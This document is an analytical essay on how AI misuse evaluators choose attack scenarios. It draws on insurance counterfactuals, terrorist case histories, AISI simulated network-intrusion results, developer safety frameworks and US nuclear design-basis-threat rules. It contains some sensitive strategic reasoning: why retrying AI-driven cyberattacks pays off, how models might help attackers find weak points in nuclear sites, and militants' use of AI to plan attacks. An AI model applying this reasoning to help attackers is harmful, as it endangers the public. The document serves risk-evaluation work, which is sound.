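Insurers usually estimate the risk of disasters from records of past losses, but those records depend partly on chance. They can examine its role by simulating other ways events could have gone, since history is only one realisation of what might have happened (Woo, 2017, *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*). The report for Lloyd's uses a thousand simulations of 110 years of Atlantic hurricanes. On average, 4.4 storms of the strongest category reached land in each simulated history, but anywhere from one to ten would be consistent with the model. An insurer whose records contained one such storm would judge the risk very differently from an insurer whose records contained nine.

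Woo, Maynard and Seria recommend asking how a past event could have turned out worse. They call each worse version a downward counterfactual. The analyst chooses a disaster or near miss, lists the conditions that shaped it, and changes them within plausible limits. The analyst then estimates the loss from each altered version and, where possible, its probability. The insurer adds these versions to its records of real events.

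In February 2013, for example, a four-foot storm surge reached Boston at low tide. If it had arrived at high tide, it would have caused a flood expected only once in a hundred years. The chance of that timing was estimated at about one in six. In July 2017, a plane preparing to land at San Francisco came within 30 metres of the ground above a taxiway where four full planes were waiting. More than 500 people might have died if the pilot had pulled up five seconds later, but a record of actual losses would not include the incident.

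People rarely study such events, partly because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. An insurer will investigate a large loss, but probably not a good year that could easily have been terrible.

The insurers' method is useful for assessing misuse because it keeps the probabilities that the bounding argument leaves out. Suppose an attack needs three independent strokes of luck to do its greatest harm, each with a one-in-six chance. All three will occur in only one of 216 attempts on average. Evaluators who use the bounding argument assume that all three occur. Evaluators who have set a cut-off for plausibility can instead use the insurers' method to decide how many to assume. They shouldn't treat missing skill the same way, because the model might supply it.

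The method is harder to apply to deliberate attacks than to storms. Woo, Maynard and Seria argue that analysts could have anticipated the attacks of 11 September 2001 from earlier events. In 1994, hijackers of an Air France plane intended to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, and in 1999 an EgyptAir pilot deliberately crashed his plane after leaving New York. These are clearly the right events to alter in hindsight, but beforehand analysts would have had to pick them out from many other failed plots, some of them secret. Analysts also have no equivalent of tide tables for calculating a terrorist's chances of success.

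### Why Aum Shinrikyo fell short

One avoidable error by WannaCry's attackers greatly reduced the attack's effect. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more serious difficulties. Bergen writes that it had tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars. It made a nerve agent and released it in the crowded Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people. An estimate of the death toll based on the cult's money, staff and choice of target would probably have been far higher.

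The Islamic State used crude chemical bombs dozens of times without causing mass deaths. It had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, but according to Bergen it never created an effective programme for weapons of mass destruction. If forty attacks had each had an independent 5% chance of causing mass deaths, there would have been about an 87% chance that at least one did. It is more likely that the same lack of expertise limited all the attacks, so their chances of success weren't independent.

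These failures are good evidence of what such groups could do without AI, so evaluators can use Aum's case to estimate the baseline. But they can't use it to drop nerve agents from the list. The failures don't reduce M, since a competent group with the same materials might have killed many more people, and a model might help the next group by providing expertise.

Expertise isn't always enough, however. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government, was solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. In 2016, a gunman whom no terrorist group had trained killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Ivins had knowledge and laboratory access that a model couldn't give anyone, but he chose a method that reached few people. M is based on the assumption that attackers want to do as much harm as possible, and many don't.

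Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers that stopped earlier groups. He cites warnings from leaders of AI companies, but these are weak evidence because the leaders may overestimate their own products. He also cites Antonia Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. She found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it shows that militants will use AI for more than propaganda.

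### What an average score hides

Repetition also affects how evaluators should score a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to break into one machine after another and steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

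In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, about two-thirds of the attack. For an attacker who can start again, the best attempt matters more than the average, because one success is enough. If the true success rate is 30%, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of finishing at least once, and ten give 97%.

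Later results show that two models can average nearly the same number of steps even though only one ever finishes. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3, a model from China, reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in AISI's April results and never finished.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
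|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 |

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, that version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the April version had failed to complete. Evaluators who had stopped testing industrial attacks in April because models lacked the skill would have been wrong within weeks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, four publicly available closed models had finished The Last Ones by the time of the Kimi K3 tests, with the strongest succeeding in six or seven of ten attempts.

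Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If a model completes the task in three of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, another ten attempts would include at least one success only about half the time. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 also changed slightly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two completions in ten attempts, and the result in May was three in ten.

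Retrying is also cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sixty Opus 4.6 runs would cost about $5,100, roughly half of what Halstead and Righetti assume an individual professional hacker could spend on an operation. Retrying would waste money if the model always failed at the same point. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the results alone whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

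Evaluators could learn more by recording where each run stops. If failures are scattered across the 32 steps, chance probably plays a large part and more attempts should help. If every run ends at the same step, the model probably lacks something that step requires, and more attempts won't help. Either way, the number of complete attacks and the furthest step reached are more useful for judging misuse than the average. AISI's charts already show the range between the best and worst runs.

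Retrying is easier in the simulation than it would be in reality because each run starts fresh, there are no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. In a real company, a failed attempt might lead the security team to close the attacker's route. But the attacker could move on to another company, so the formula may still apply across many weakly defended targets even when it fails for any single one.

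Against a well-defended target, the chance of success may be so low that repeated attempts hardly help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that OpenAI's model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers need to avoid detection to keep trying against the same target, and on this measure the newer model would help them little more than the older one.

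## When one scenario can stand for others

Evaluators who test one attack and draw conclusions about others assume that the tested attack covers the rest. An attack covers others *in consequence* if none of them would do more harm. It covers them *in capability* if a model that can't help with the tested attack can't help with the others either.

The plausible worst case sets an upper limit on the harm that any attack on the list could do. But a developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to conclude from the model's failure on a test that it can't help with any catastrophic attack. That conclusion holds only if a model that can't help with the tested attack also can't help with the others, and choosing the most harmful attack doesn't guarantee this.

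### Why the worst attack is a poor test on its own

Suppose, for simplicity, that a single number measures a model's ability, and that each attack has a minimum ability at which a model becomes useful to the attacker. The figures below are invented.

| Attack | Deaths if it succeeds | Ability at which a model starts to help |
|---|---|---|
| D | 200 | 2 |
| E | 2,000 | 4 |
| F | 20,000 | 6 |
| G | 1,000,000 | 9 |

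Attack G can stand for the others when assessing consequences because it is the most harmful, while Attack D can stand for them when assessing capability because it is the easiest. A single attack could serve both purposes only if it were both the most harmful and the easiest.

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards to any model that could help someone kill 1,000 people or more. Its new model has an ability of 5 and fails on G by a wide margin. If the developer tested only the worst case, it would release the model without safeguards, even though the model could help with an attack that kills 2,000.

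The April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview show a similar pattern, since the model could finish the simulated attack on a company network but not the one on an industrial control system. Evaluators who had tested only the industrial attack, because physical damage seemed worse, would have missed what the model could do to a company. (Neither simulation represents a catastrophe, so this illustrates only that a model can fail one attack and complete another.)

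A more harmful attack isn't always harder to carry out. WannaCry, for example, would have done far more damage without its kill switch and would have been no harder to write. Among close variants of one attack, the worst may therefore be as easy as the rest, so a single test can cover both the most harmful variant and the easiest. This is much less likely across different kinds of attack, partly because someone would probably already have carried out an attack that was both easy and enormously harmful.

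### The easiest route to the threshold

The developer in the example should have tested Attack E, the easiest of the attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. Let H(s) again be the harm from scenario *s*, let d(s) be the ability at which a model starts to help with it, and let T be the harm threshold. The test the developer needs is at the level

e(T) = min { d(s) : H(s) ≥ T }.

With T at 1,000 deaths, e(T) is 4. If a test shows that a model is below that level, the model can't help with E, F or G, so they don't need separate tests. This formula finds the least ability given a minimum harm, whereas the formula for the plausible worst case found the greatest harm given a minimum probability.

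Goemans and colleagues' advice to start with the easiest scenarios works only with such a minimum level of harm, because the easiest way to hurt someone requires no AI. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. At California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, D would become the attack to test, and models with half the ability would not be cleared.

Testing G is still useful. Models with abilities of 5 and 9 would both pass the test on E, but the first could help with attacks that kill thousands and the second with an attack that kills a million. If the developer knew only that both had crossed the threshold, it might give them equally strong safeguards. The developer therefore needs to test the easiest route to the threshold to decide whether safeguards are necessary, and the attack with the worst outcome to decide how strong they should be.

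No single number measures a model's ability. A model could be good at chemistry and poor at virology, so failing a virus test would be little evidence that it couldn't help with nerve agents. Evaluators therefore need to test several "easiest routes", enough that every attack above the threshold demands at least as much of the same skills as one of the tests. In cybersecurity, a test of elite exploits covers destructive worms if Halstead and Righetti are right that nobody can build a serious worm without one of these exploits, but it doesn't cover an attack on a power company that begins with a stolen password.

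Which attacks a test covers also depends on the attacker's skill. A novice needs help with almost everything, while an expert group may need help with only one last step. A model that can't help a novice complete an attack might still give experts what they lack, so a capability test with novices doesn't cover expert groups. Testing with experts doesn't cover novices either, because a model could teach beginners a great deal that experts already know.

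The same reasoning applies to the proxy tasks that evaluators use in place of real attacks. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of a set of voluntary guidelines, advises that proxy tasks for testing safeguards should be "at least as easy" as the real-world outcome. If the proxy were harder, a team could fail at it and still be able to cause the harm.

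NIST describes two ways to know that a task is easy enough. One is to test a step of the attack itself. Weak performance on that step strongly indicates that the model would do badly on the whole attack, provided the attacker can't avoid the step. The other is to use a loosely related task that experts consider much simpler, such as spotting flaws in short snippets of code instead of in real software. This relies on the experts' judgement, which may be wrong because language models are known to fail at things people find easy while managing much harder ones.

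### How developers choose their scenarios

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds based on computing power, estimated risk, model capabilities or outcomes. Capability thresholds, which name an ability that would be dangerous without safeguards, are the most common. Developers who set outcome-based thresholds start from intolerable outcomes and work back to the attack scenarios that could cause them.

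Meta starts from outcomes. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, covers risks that meet four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome "as described" without general-purpose AI.
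- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the effects at once, or can't feasibly prevent them once the outcome has occurred.

Meta uses "plausible" differently from the British risk register. It asks whether someone can trace and simulate a path to the outcome, and sets no minimum probability. This avoids wrongly excluding an attack because nobody could carry it out before the model existed, but it also excludes very little, so most of the selection depends on the other criteria.

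The net-new criterion is broader than it first appears because, as Meta explains, the words "as described" include the attack's scale, its cost and who carries it out. Terrorists have built large bombs without AI, but a large bomb built by someone who previously couldn't have made one could still count as net new. The requirement that the outcome be catastrophic keeps such an attack off the list, though Meta gives no figure for what counts as catastrophic.

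OpenAI uses nearly the same criteria and acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework influenced them. It also requires risks to be measurable, meaning that it can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm. This is a sensible condition for a testing programme, but it can exclude a dangerous attack only because nobody has devised a good test for it. OpenAI places some such risks in a separate research category. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates to 2023 and that the company is now rewriting it.

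Both companies define scenarios at more than one level of difficulty.

| Developer and field | Less demanding scenario | More demanding scenario |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | A novice creates a known threat | An expert develops a highly dangerous new one, or the model completes the laboratory work itself |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits operationally relevant flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
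| Meta, biology and chemistry | People with low or moderate skill obtain a known weapon of medium impact | A highly skilled group obtains a known weapon of high impact, or develops a new one |

OpenAI's two levels nearly match the rule derived above. The High level describes an easier route to severe harm, and the Critical level describes attacks that would be harder to enable and probably worse. Because the listed routes are joined by "or", a model that is good at only one of them still crosses the threshold. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it cited the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

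Meta's list omits unskilled people who obtain a high-impact weapon. That omission is harmless if high-impact weapons are harder to make and use than medium-impact ones, because a model that can't help with the easier weapon can't help with the harder one. Meta doesn't give this reason, and the assumption could be wrong. For example, a contagious agent spreads by itself, so an attacker might find it easier to deliver than a chemical.

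In cybersecurity, Meta explicitly relies on cover in capability. It starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, each with one target and minimal defences. If the model solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta concludes that the cyber risk is "moderate or lower" and needs no realistic tests. This test is quite sensitive, because if the challenges were all equally hard and the attempts independent, a model would reach 75% by succeeding in about 13% of single attempts. A model that reaches 75% in any category moves on to harder tests, such as breaking into a network of many machines without setting off any alerts.

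The simple challenges don't test whether a model can deceive people. Meta lists large-scale targeted phishing among the abilities that could enable one of its catastrophic cyberattacks, and a model doesn't need to solve capture-the-flag puzzles to write a convincing email. Failure on the puzzles is therefore evidence only about attacks that depend on breaking into software. Meta assesses large-scale fraud separately, by looking for the biggest bottlenecks in existing scams.

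Google DeepMind must choose scenarios, because nobody can estimate the additional harm in its cyber threshold without first deciding which attacks to consider. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that would require this choice.

### What public bodies ask for

NIST comes closest to asking for a spread of scenarios. For chemical and biological misuse, it suggests that developers first identify representative scenarios at "different scales of potential harm", then assess how severe the harm could be in each, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely the model is to remove the obstacles. NIST's example scenarios include a contagious agent that starts an epidemic, a chemical or non-contagious agent released in a crowded place, and a new or enhanced agent. Its example attackers are a lone actor or small group with little expertise, an individual with advanced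 scientific training, and an organised violent group.

The draft and the companies' frameworks measure a model against different baselines. NIST tells developers to compare it with the tools already available, including existing AI models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021, and Meta compares with a world without general-purpose AI. If last year's model already helps with an attack, a developer following NIST might drop that attack when testing an equally capable new model, but OpenAI and Meta would have to keep it. NIST's baseline is better for judging what one release adds. The companies' fixed baselines keep an attack on the list even if each new model adds only a little to the one before.

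NIST's guidelines are voluntary, and the agency doesn't appear to have published a final version. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Developers can sign it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk.

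Regulation can widen the range of scenarios a developer considers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address specific regulatory obligations, and the document has risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion, which is closely related to manipulation, from its own Preparedness Framework in 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's explanation that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm, and finds it unconvincing.

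A list of scenarios can also miss attacks that nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The study predates the latest version of Meta's framework and covers only written commitments, so companies may do more than it records. Testing a basic skill offers some protection against unforeseen attacks, because a model that lacks the skill will fail at any attack that requires it, but this doesn't help with attacks that require a skill nobody tested.

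### The lone attacker with a virus

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that developers focus on too narrow a set of threats. Rebecca Hersman formerly directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. They accept that companies should worry about pandemics, but think the field's excessive focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves too little attention for states and organised groups, and for chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person.

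Their main objection is that testing for one threat doesn't cover the capabilities needed for another. Making and using a nerve agent involves entirely different technical steps from making and using a virus, so they call pandemic risks "not an adequate proxy for other threats". They don't dispute that a pandemic would be worse. A virus test could therefore be the right way to look for the greatest possible harm and still be useless for showing that a model can't help with a chemical attack.

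OpenAI's framework groups biological and chemical threats into one category, prioritises biological tests, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Its reason is that biological threats are potentially more severe. But the severity of an attack doesn't show how capable a model is of helping with it. To justify using biological results for the whole category, OpenAI would have to show that a model becomes useful for biological attacks no later than for chemical ones.

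The practical damage may be limited, because OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats once a model reaches High on the biological tests. The arrangement fails only for a model that could give dangerous chemical help before dangerous biological help. Hersman and Nelson offer no evidence that such a model exists, and their article is an opinion piece that doesn't survey the companies' tests. But a developer can't rule out such a model by running more virus tests, and a modest set of chemical tests would check for one more directly.

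They also suggest that someone who asks an AI about chemical weapons or explosives today may be rehearsing for a biological attack. This is a better argument for monitoring users than for adding evaluations. A company could watch for suspicious questions about chemicals even if it were certain that its model gave no useful answers.

almauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a sceptical reply to their article, thinks both the pandemic scenario and the proposed alternatives are overblown. He grants that an unrestricted model could help someone handle, grow and store a pathogen, but considers obtaining the right strain and dispersing it successfully to be big obstacles that remain. He also asks why an angry loner would bother when he could buy a rifle. The rifle is a good guide to what most attackers will do. It's a weaker reason to drop the virus, because Aum Shinrikyo had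 easier ways to kill people and still chose a nerve agent.

### The case for testing ordinary attacks

If most attackers would choose guns and explosives, evaluators might do better to test for those. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues this in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons. Police described a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. Brobst wants AI companies to give conventional threats similar importance to weapons of mass destruction, and to consider how likely an attack is as well as how large it would be.

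Brobst compares pairs of attacks to show how much knowledge might matter. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people, while the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168. Attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino and 130 in Paris. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which a model could improve.

The comparison shows that conventional attacks vary greatly in lethality, but it's weak evidence for how much AI would add. Brobst picked the pairs, and the attackers differed in numbers, targets and luck. The Boston bombers already had written instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine, and the Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, manuals and a novel. Both groups had access to more information than they used.

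Even so, tests of harder attacks don't cover these. A model could become useful to a bomb-maker long before it could help anyone with a virus, so a model that fails a pandemic test may still be able to help someone build a bomb. OpenAI leaves these attacks out because they fall below its harm threshold. An attack like the Oklahoma City bombing is far below that threshold, though well above California's.

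### The reply that the frameworks are meant to be narrow

Developers don't claim that their catastrophic-risk frameworks cover every kind of harm. OpenAI handles lesser harms by other means, and Meta uses its other "safety and integrity processes" for harms that don't meet its four criteria, though it describes those harms as serious. One practical reason to concentrate on the most severe risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that preparing for them may take a lot of money and time, so developers need to start well before release.

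When a model crosses a threshold, the company may have to withhold it or stop developing it. If help with an ordinary bomb triggered the same response, companies might have to restrict models that are only slightly more useful than a library, or weaken the response so much that it did little about any threat. Companies can reasonably apply strict rules to a few attacks and lighter measures, such as refusals and monitoring, to the rest.

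This answers much of Brobst's criticism, if the lighter measures exist and work. The companies could strengthen the reply by publishing how they test how much their models help with conventional attacks, even if no result would stop a release. Such tests should take relatively little work, since evaluators can begin with automated questions.

The reply is much weaker against Hersman and Nelson's argument about chemical weapons. OpenAI and Meta both include chemical weapons in their catastrophic-risk frameworks, so neither can justify the lack of a separate chemical test by saying that chemical weapons are out of scope. Each has to show that its biological tests would detect dangerous help with chemical weapons, or test for that help directly.

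## How planners of physical security specify the attacker

The US government specifies the attacker that a nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. Officials call this description a design basis threat. Unlike the UK's reasonable worst case, it describes an attacker rather than an event and is legally binding on plant owners.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979. The University of Texas working paper *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013) traces the idea to reactor safety, where engineers design a plant to withstand a specified accident.

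### What the rule contains

NRC staff assess the threat to civilian sites, starting from national intelligence estimates, and the commissioners decide what goes into the rule. The current version, the 2007 final rule *Design Basis Threat*, set permanent, general requirements similar to those the commission had imposed by order in April 2003.

The details are classified, but the public text in the eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* describes two attacks, one meant to release radiation and the other to steal material for a bomb. The attackers have almost the same attributes in both.

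| Attribute | What the public text specifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One group, several groups or separate individuals, using one or more entry points | How many people |
| Training | Military skills, willingness to die, and enough knowledge to find the right equipment | |
| Inside help | Someone who gives information, takes part in the attack, or both | How many insiders |
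| Weapons and tools | Automatic weapons, and explosives carried by hand | Quantities and the full list |
| Vehicles | Transport by land or water, and vehicle bombs on either | The size of the bomb |
| Cyber | "A cyber attack" | Everything else |

The press has reported some of the missing numbers. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, the NRC assumed three attackers and one passive insider before September 2001, and news reports put the later figure at five or six attackers, possibly with one or two insiders.

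The description covers only the attackers the owner must deal with. Since 1967, US regulations have excused owners from defending against enemies of the state such as foreign armies, a rule prompted by fears of Cuban attacks on plants in Florida. The government may consider stronger attackers credible, whether or not it acts against them. A design basis threat is therefore usually less severe than the plausible worst case for the site.

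### From the description to a tested defence

Planners first work out which combinations of targets attackers would have to destroy or disable to cause a release of radiation. The NRC calls each combination a target set. Planners then arrange sensors to detect the attackers, barriers to delay them, and armed guards to stop them before they can disable a full set. The current rules require at least ten armed responders.

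Much of this depends on how long attackers need to finish after the guards detect them, and how long an adequate force needs to reach them. The defence requires the second time to be shorter than the first. Critics of the NRC have offered figures for both. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, projects that a well-trained team inside a site could within minutes do enough damage to cause a meltdown. The Project on Government Oversight cites official timelines under which a police SWAT team would take one and a half to two hours to engage the attackers. If both are right, outside police can't replace guards at the site unless the barriers hold for about two hours.

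The NRC has tested these defences with mock attacks since 1991. A team plays attackers who fit the design basis threat, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Critics say the exercises can leave out an insider who takes part in the attack, so they may be easier than the rule implies. An industry representative replied that the mock attackers receive inside information, but this amounts only to a passive insider.

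In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-run mock attacks. By 2028 plant owners will run the exercises while the NRC observes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The new inspection programme will use about half the resources of the old one, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). An owner who stages the test has less reason than a regulator to look for an attack that would succeed. Goemans and colleagues raise the same worry about AI developers who choose their own proxy tasks.

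### Why a physical attacker is easier to specify

If planners specify the number of attackers and their training, weapons, vehicle bomb and inside help, they can prepare for that attack and also cover all those by less capable attackers, without having to imagine each one. For example, a defence that stops six attackers should also stop four who are no better trained or equipped.

This stops working when an attacker exceeds the list in any respect. Four people with a weapon that isn't on the list may be harder to stop than six people without it. But planners can at least tell which attackers the list doesn't cover, because they can count people and compare weapons.

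The attributes also limit what the attack can do. A small group can be in only a few places at once and can carry only a limited load, so planners can work out which target sets are within its reach. On this basis, the NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would exempt an owner from most of the physical security requirements if the owner can show that the listed attackers couldn't cause a release above set radiation limits, even if nobody detected or resisted them. The reasoning resembles the inability argument in Goemans and colleagues' safety case.

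Planners also benefit from working with a fixed site. They know where the reactor, the control room and the cooling-water intakes are, and they can stage a mock attack on the real buildings, while evaluators of an AI model have neither advantage.

The description of the attacker doesn't have to be exactly right, either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. The guidance recommends several independent layers of protection around each target and the strictest security for the most sensitive material. Attackers who are somewhat better than expected at one thing, such as getting past a fence, still have to defeat the other layers.

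### When attackers exceed the description

The NRC used to plan for only three attackers, partly because intelligence agencies expected to detect any larger conspiracy. Nineteen hijackers then carried out the 11 September 2001 attacks without being caught beforehand.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, defends the smaller figure by counting those attacks as four separate ones, each by three or four people. That team size is slightly too low, because the teams averaged nearly five members. A plant prepared for five or six attackers would therefore have little margin against even one such team.

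Critics want the NRC to assume at least 12 to 14 attackers. There are precedents for groups larger than six. Ten gunmen attacked Mumbai in 2008. In November 2007, two groups of four men broke into, or tried to break into, the Pelindaba nuclear research centre in South Africa from different sides. One group spent 45 minutes inside and reached the emergency control centre before an alarm drove it off. Kirkham and Kuperman think the ease with which the men disabled several layers of security strongly suggests they had inside information.

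Planners find it harder to estimate the number of insiders than the number of armed outsiders. A man suspected of belonging to al-Qaeda worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 after passing federal background checks. Thefts from highly secure sites outside the nuclear industry have also often involved several insiders working together, yet the design basis threat reportedly includes only one or two.

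### How cost and politics move the line

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NRC had set its new threat and concluded in 2006 that the process needed improvement. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, who draw on that review, intelligence staff had proposed a list of weapons that included rocket-propelled grenades and a heavy sniper rifle, and the NRC removed both after hearing from the industry. The NRC also reduced the size of the vehicle bomb after companies argued that the original wouldn't be "reasonable or practical" to defend against.

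The industry replied that reactor containments already withstand rocket-propelled grenades. Kirkham and Kuperman answer that attackers could also use the grenades to get into the plant. They add that if plants could already cope with the weapon, the NRC would have had no reason to remove it when companies complained.

The NRC generally holds that security means balancing risks against costs, because nobody can reduce the risk to zero. That is hard to reconcile with a statute under which the agency isn't supposed to consider economic cost when ensuring adequate protection of the public.

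The NRC has a better answer on aircraft. It leaves them out of the design basis threat because private guards can't own fighter jets or surface-to-air missiles, so defending against an air attack is the military's job. It also points out that plant owners must already have plans for large fires and explosions. But it requires designers of new reactors to allow for the impact of an airliner, and Kirkham and Kuperman call this inconsistent, since the threat is either credible or not. The NRC could reply that changing a design costs much less than rebuilding a finished plant. That would be a sensible reason to treat new and existing reactors differently, but it is unrelated to what terrorists can do.

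Cost can fairly determine how much protection a company should pay for, but it isn't evidence about attackers. When a regulator drops weapons from the list because defending against them is expensive, the official description of the attacker still looks like a judgement about terrorists, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for the threats left out. The Department of Energy, which guards its own nuclear material, reportedly assumes an attacking force three times as large as the one the NRC assumes and includes the weapons the NRC dropped, although both start from the same national intelligence estimates.

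Kirkham and Kuperman therefore recommend that every site that poses a catastrophic risk use the same design basis threat, and that the government supply whatever protection private owners can't. In 2007 the GAO made a similar recommendation, but only for sites holding the material most useful for a bomb.

The NRC's June 2026 proposal would keep the same attacker but loosen the requirements for defending against it. Owners could choose their own number of armed responders and, with the commission's approval, rely entirely on the police. Guards would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. "High assurance" of protection would become "reasonable assurance", which the commission has regarded as equivalent since 2016. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also changes drug testing and other rules, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over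 30 years. The package still appears to be a proposal, since ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule, from October, as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

The NRC argues that modern sensors and well-trained guards make many of the old detailed requirements unnecessary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects most strongly to a new goal for the defence. Guards must currently prevent serious damage to the reactor core, but under the proposal they would only have to prevent a release above set radiation limits. The group says the releases this allows could still be worse than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC expects existing reactors to meet the new goal by continuing to prevent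 core damage. Protection can change even when the description of the attacker stays the same, because it also depends on what the defence has to prevent and how reliably.

### Attackers who plan around the defence

Terrorists, unlike accidents, can respond to a defence. If a plant strengthens its gates, attackers may come by water, or choose a chemical works instead. Critics of the design basis threat say it ignores this because planners treat the likelihood of each attack as fixed. Some would replace it with game theory. The defender would assume that attackers will choose whichever attack offers them the highest expected gain, and would spend money to reduce that gain. A target that is already well protected would then get no more money, even if a successful attack on it would be terrible.

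Kirkham and Kuperman doubt that this would work better. The defender would need to know how much each group values each kind of destruction, and many game-theoretic models assume that attackers know how well every target is protected. Such a model wouldn't have predicted that al-Qaeda would drop the idea of flying a plane into a nuclear plant as part of the September 2001 plot. The group did so because it wrongly believed that the airspace was restricted and that the plane would be shot down.

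The same case favours keeping the details of the design basis threat secret, since attackers can't easily plan to exceed a limit they don't know. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the limit is reasonable, and most of what they know about the numbers comes from leaks and congressional testimony.

### What AI might add

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought together nuclear security experts and AI developers. They focused on theft of bomb material and sabotage of nuclear sites. The Frontier Model Forum concluded that AI is more likely to speed up existing threats than to create entirely new ones, mainly by gathering scattered public information, helping to plan attacks and deceiving staff.

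*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a fuller report on the discussions, divides an attack into choosing a target, planning and execution. The experts expected AI to help most with the first two. Regulators and courts have published more about nuclear sites than most people could analyse unaided, and a model might use this material to find the sites' weak points or infer what officials have blacked out. Some experts noted that older software can also sift large amounts of data, so they were unsure how much the newest models add.

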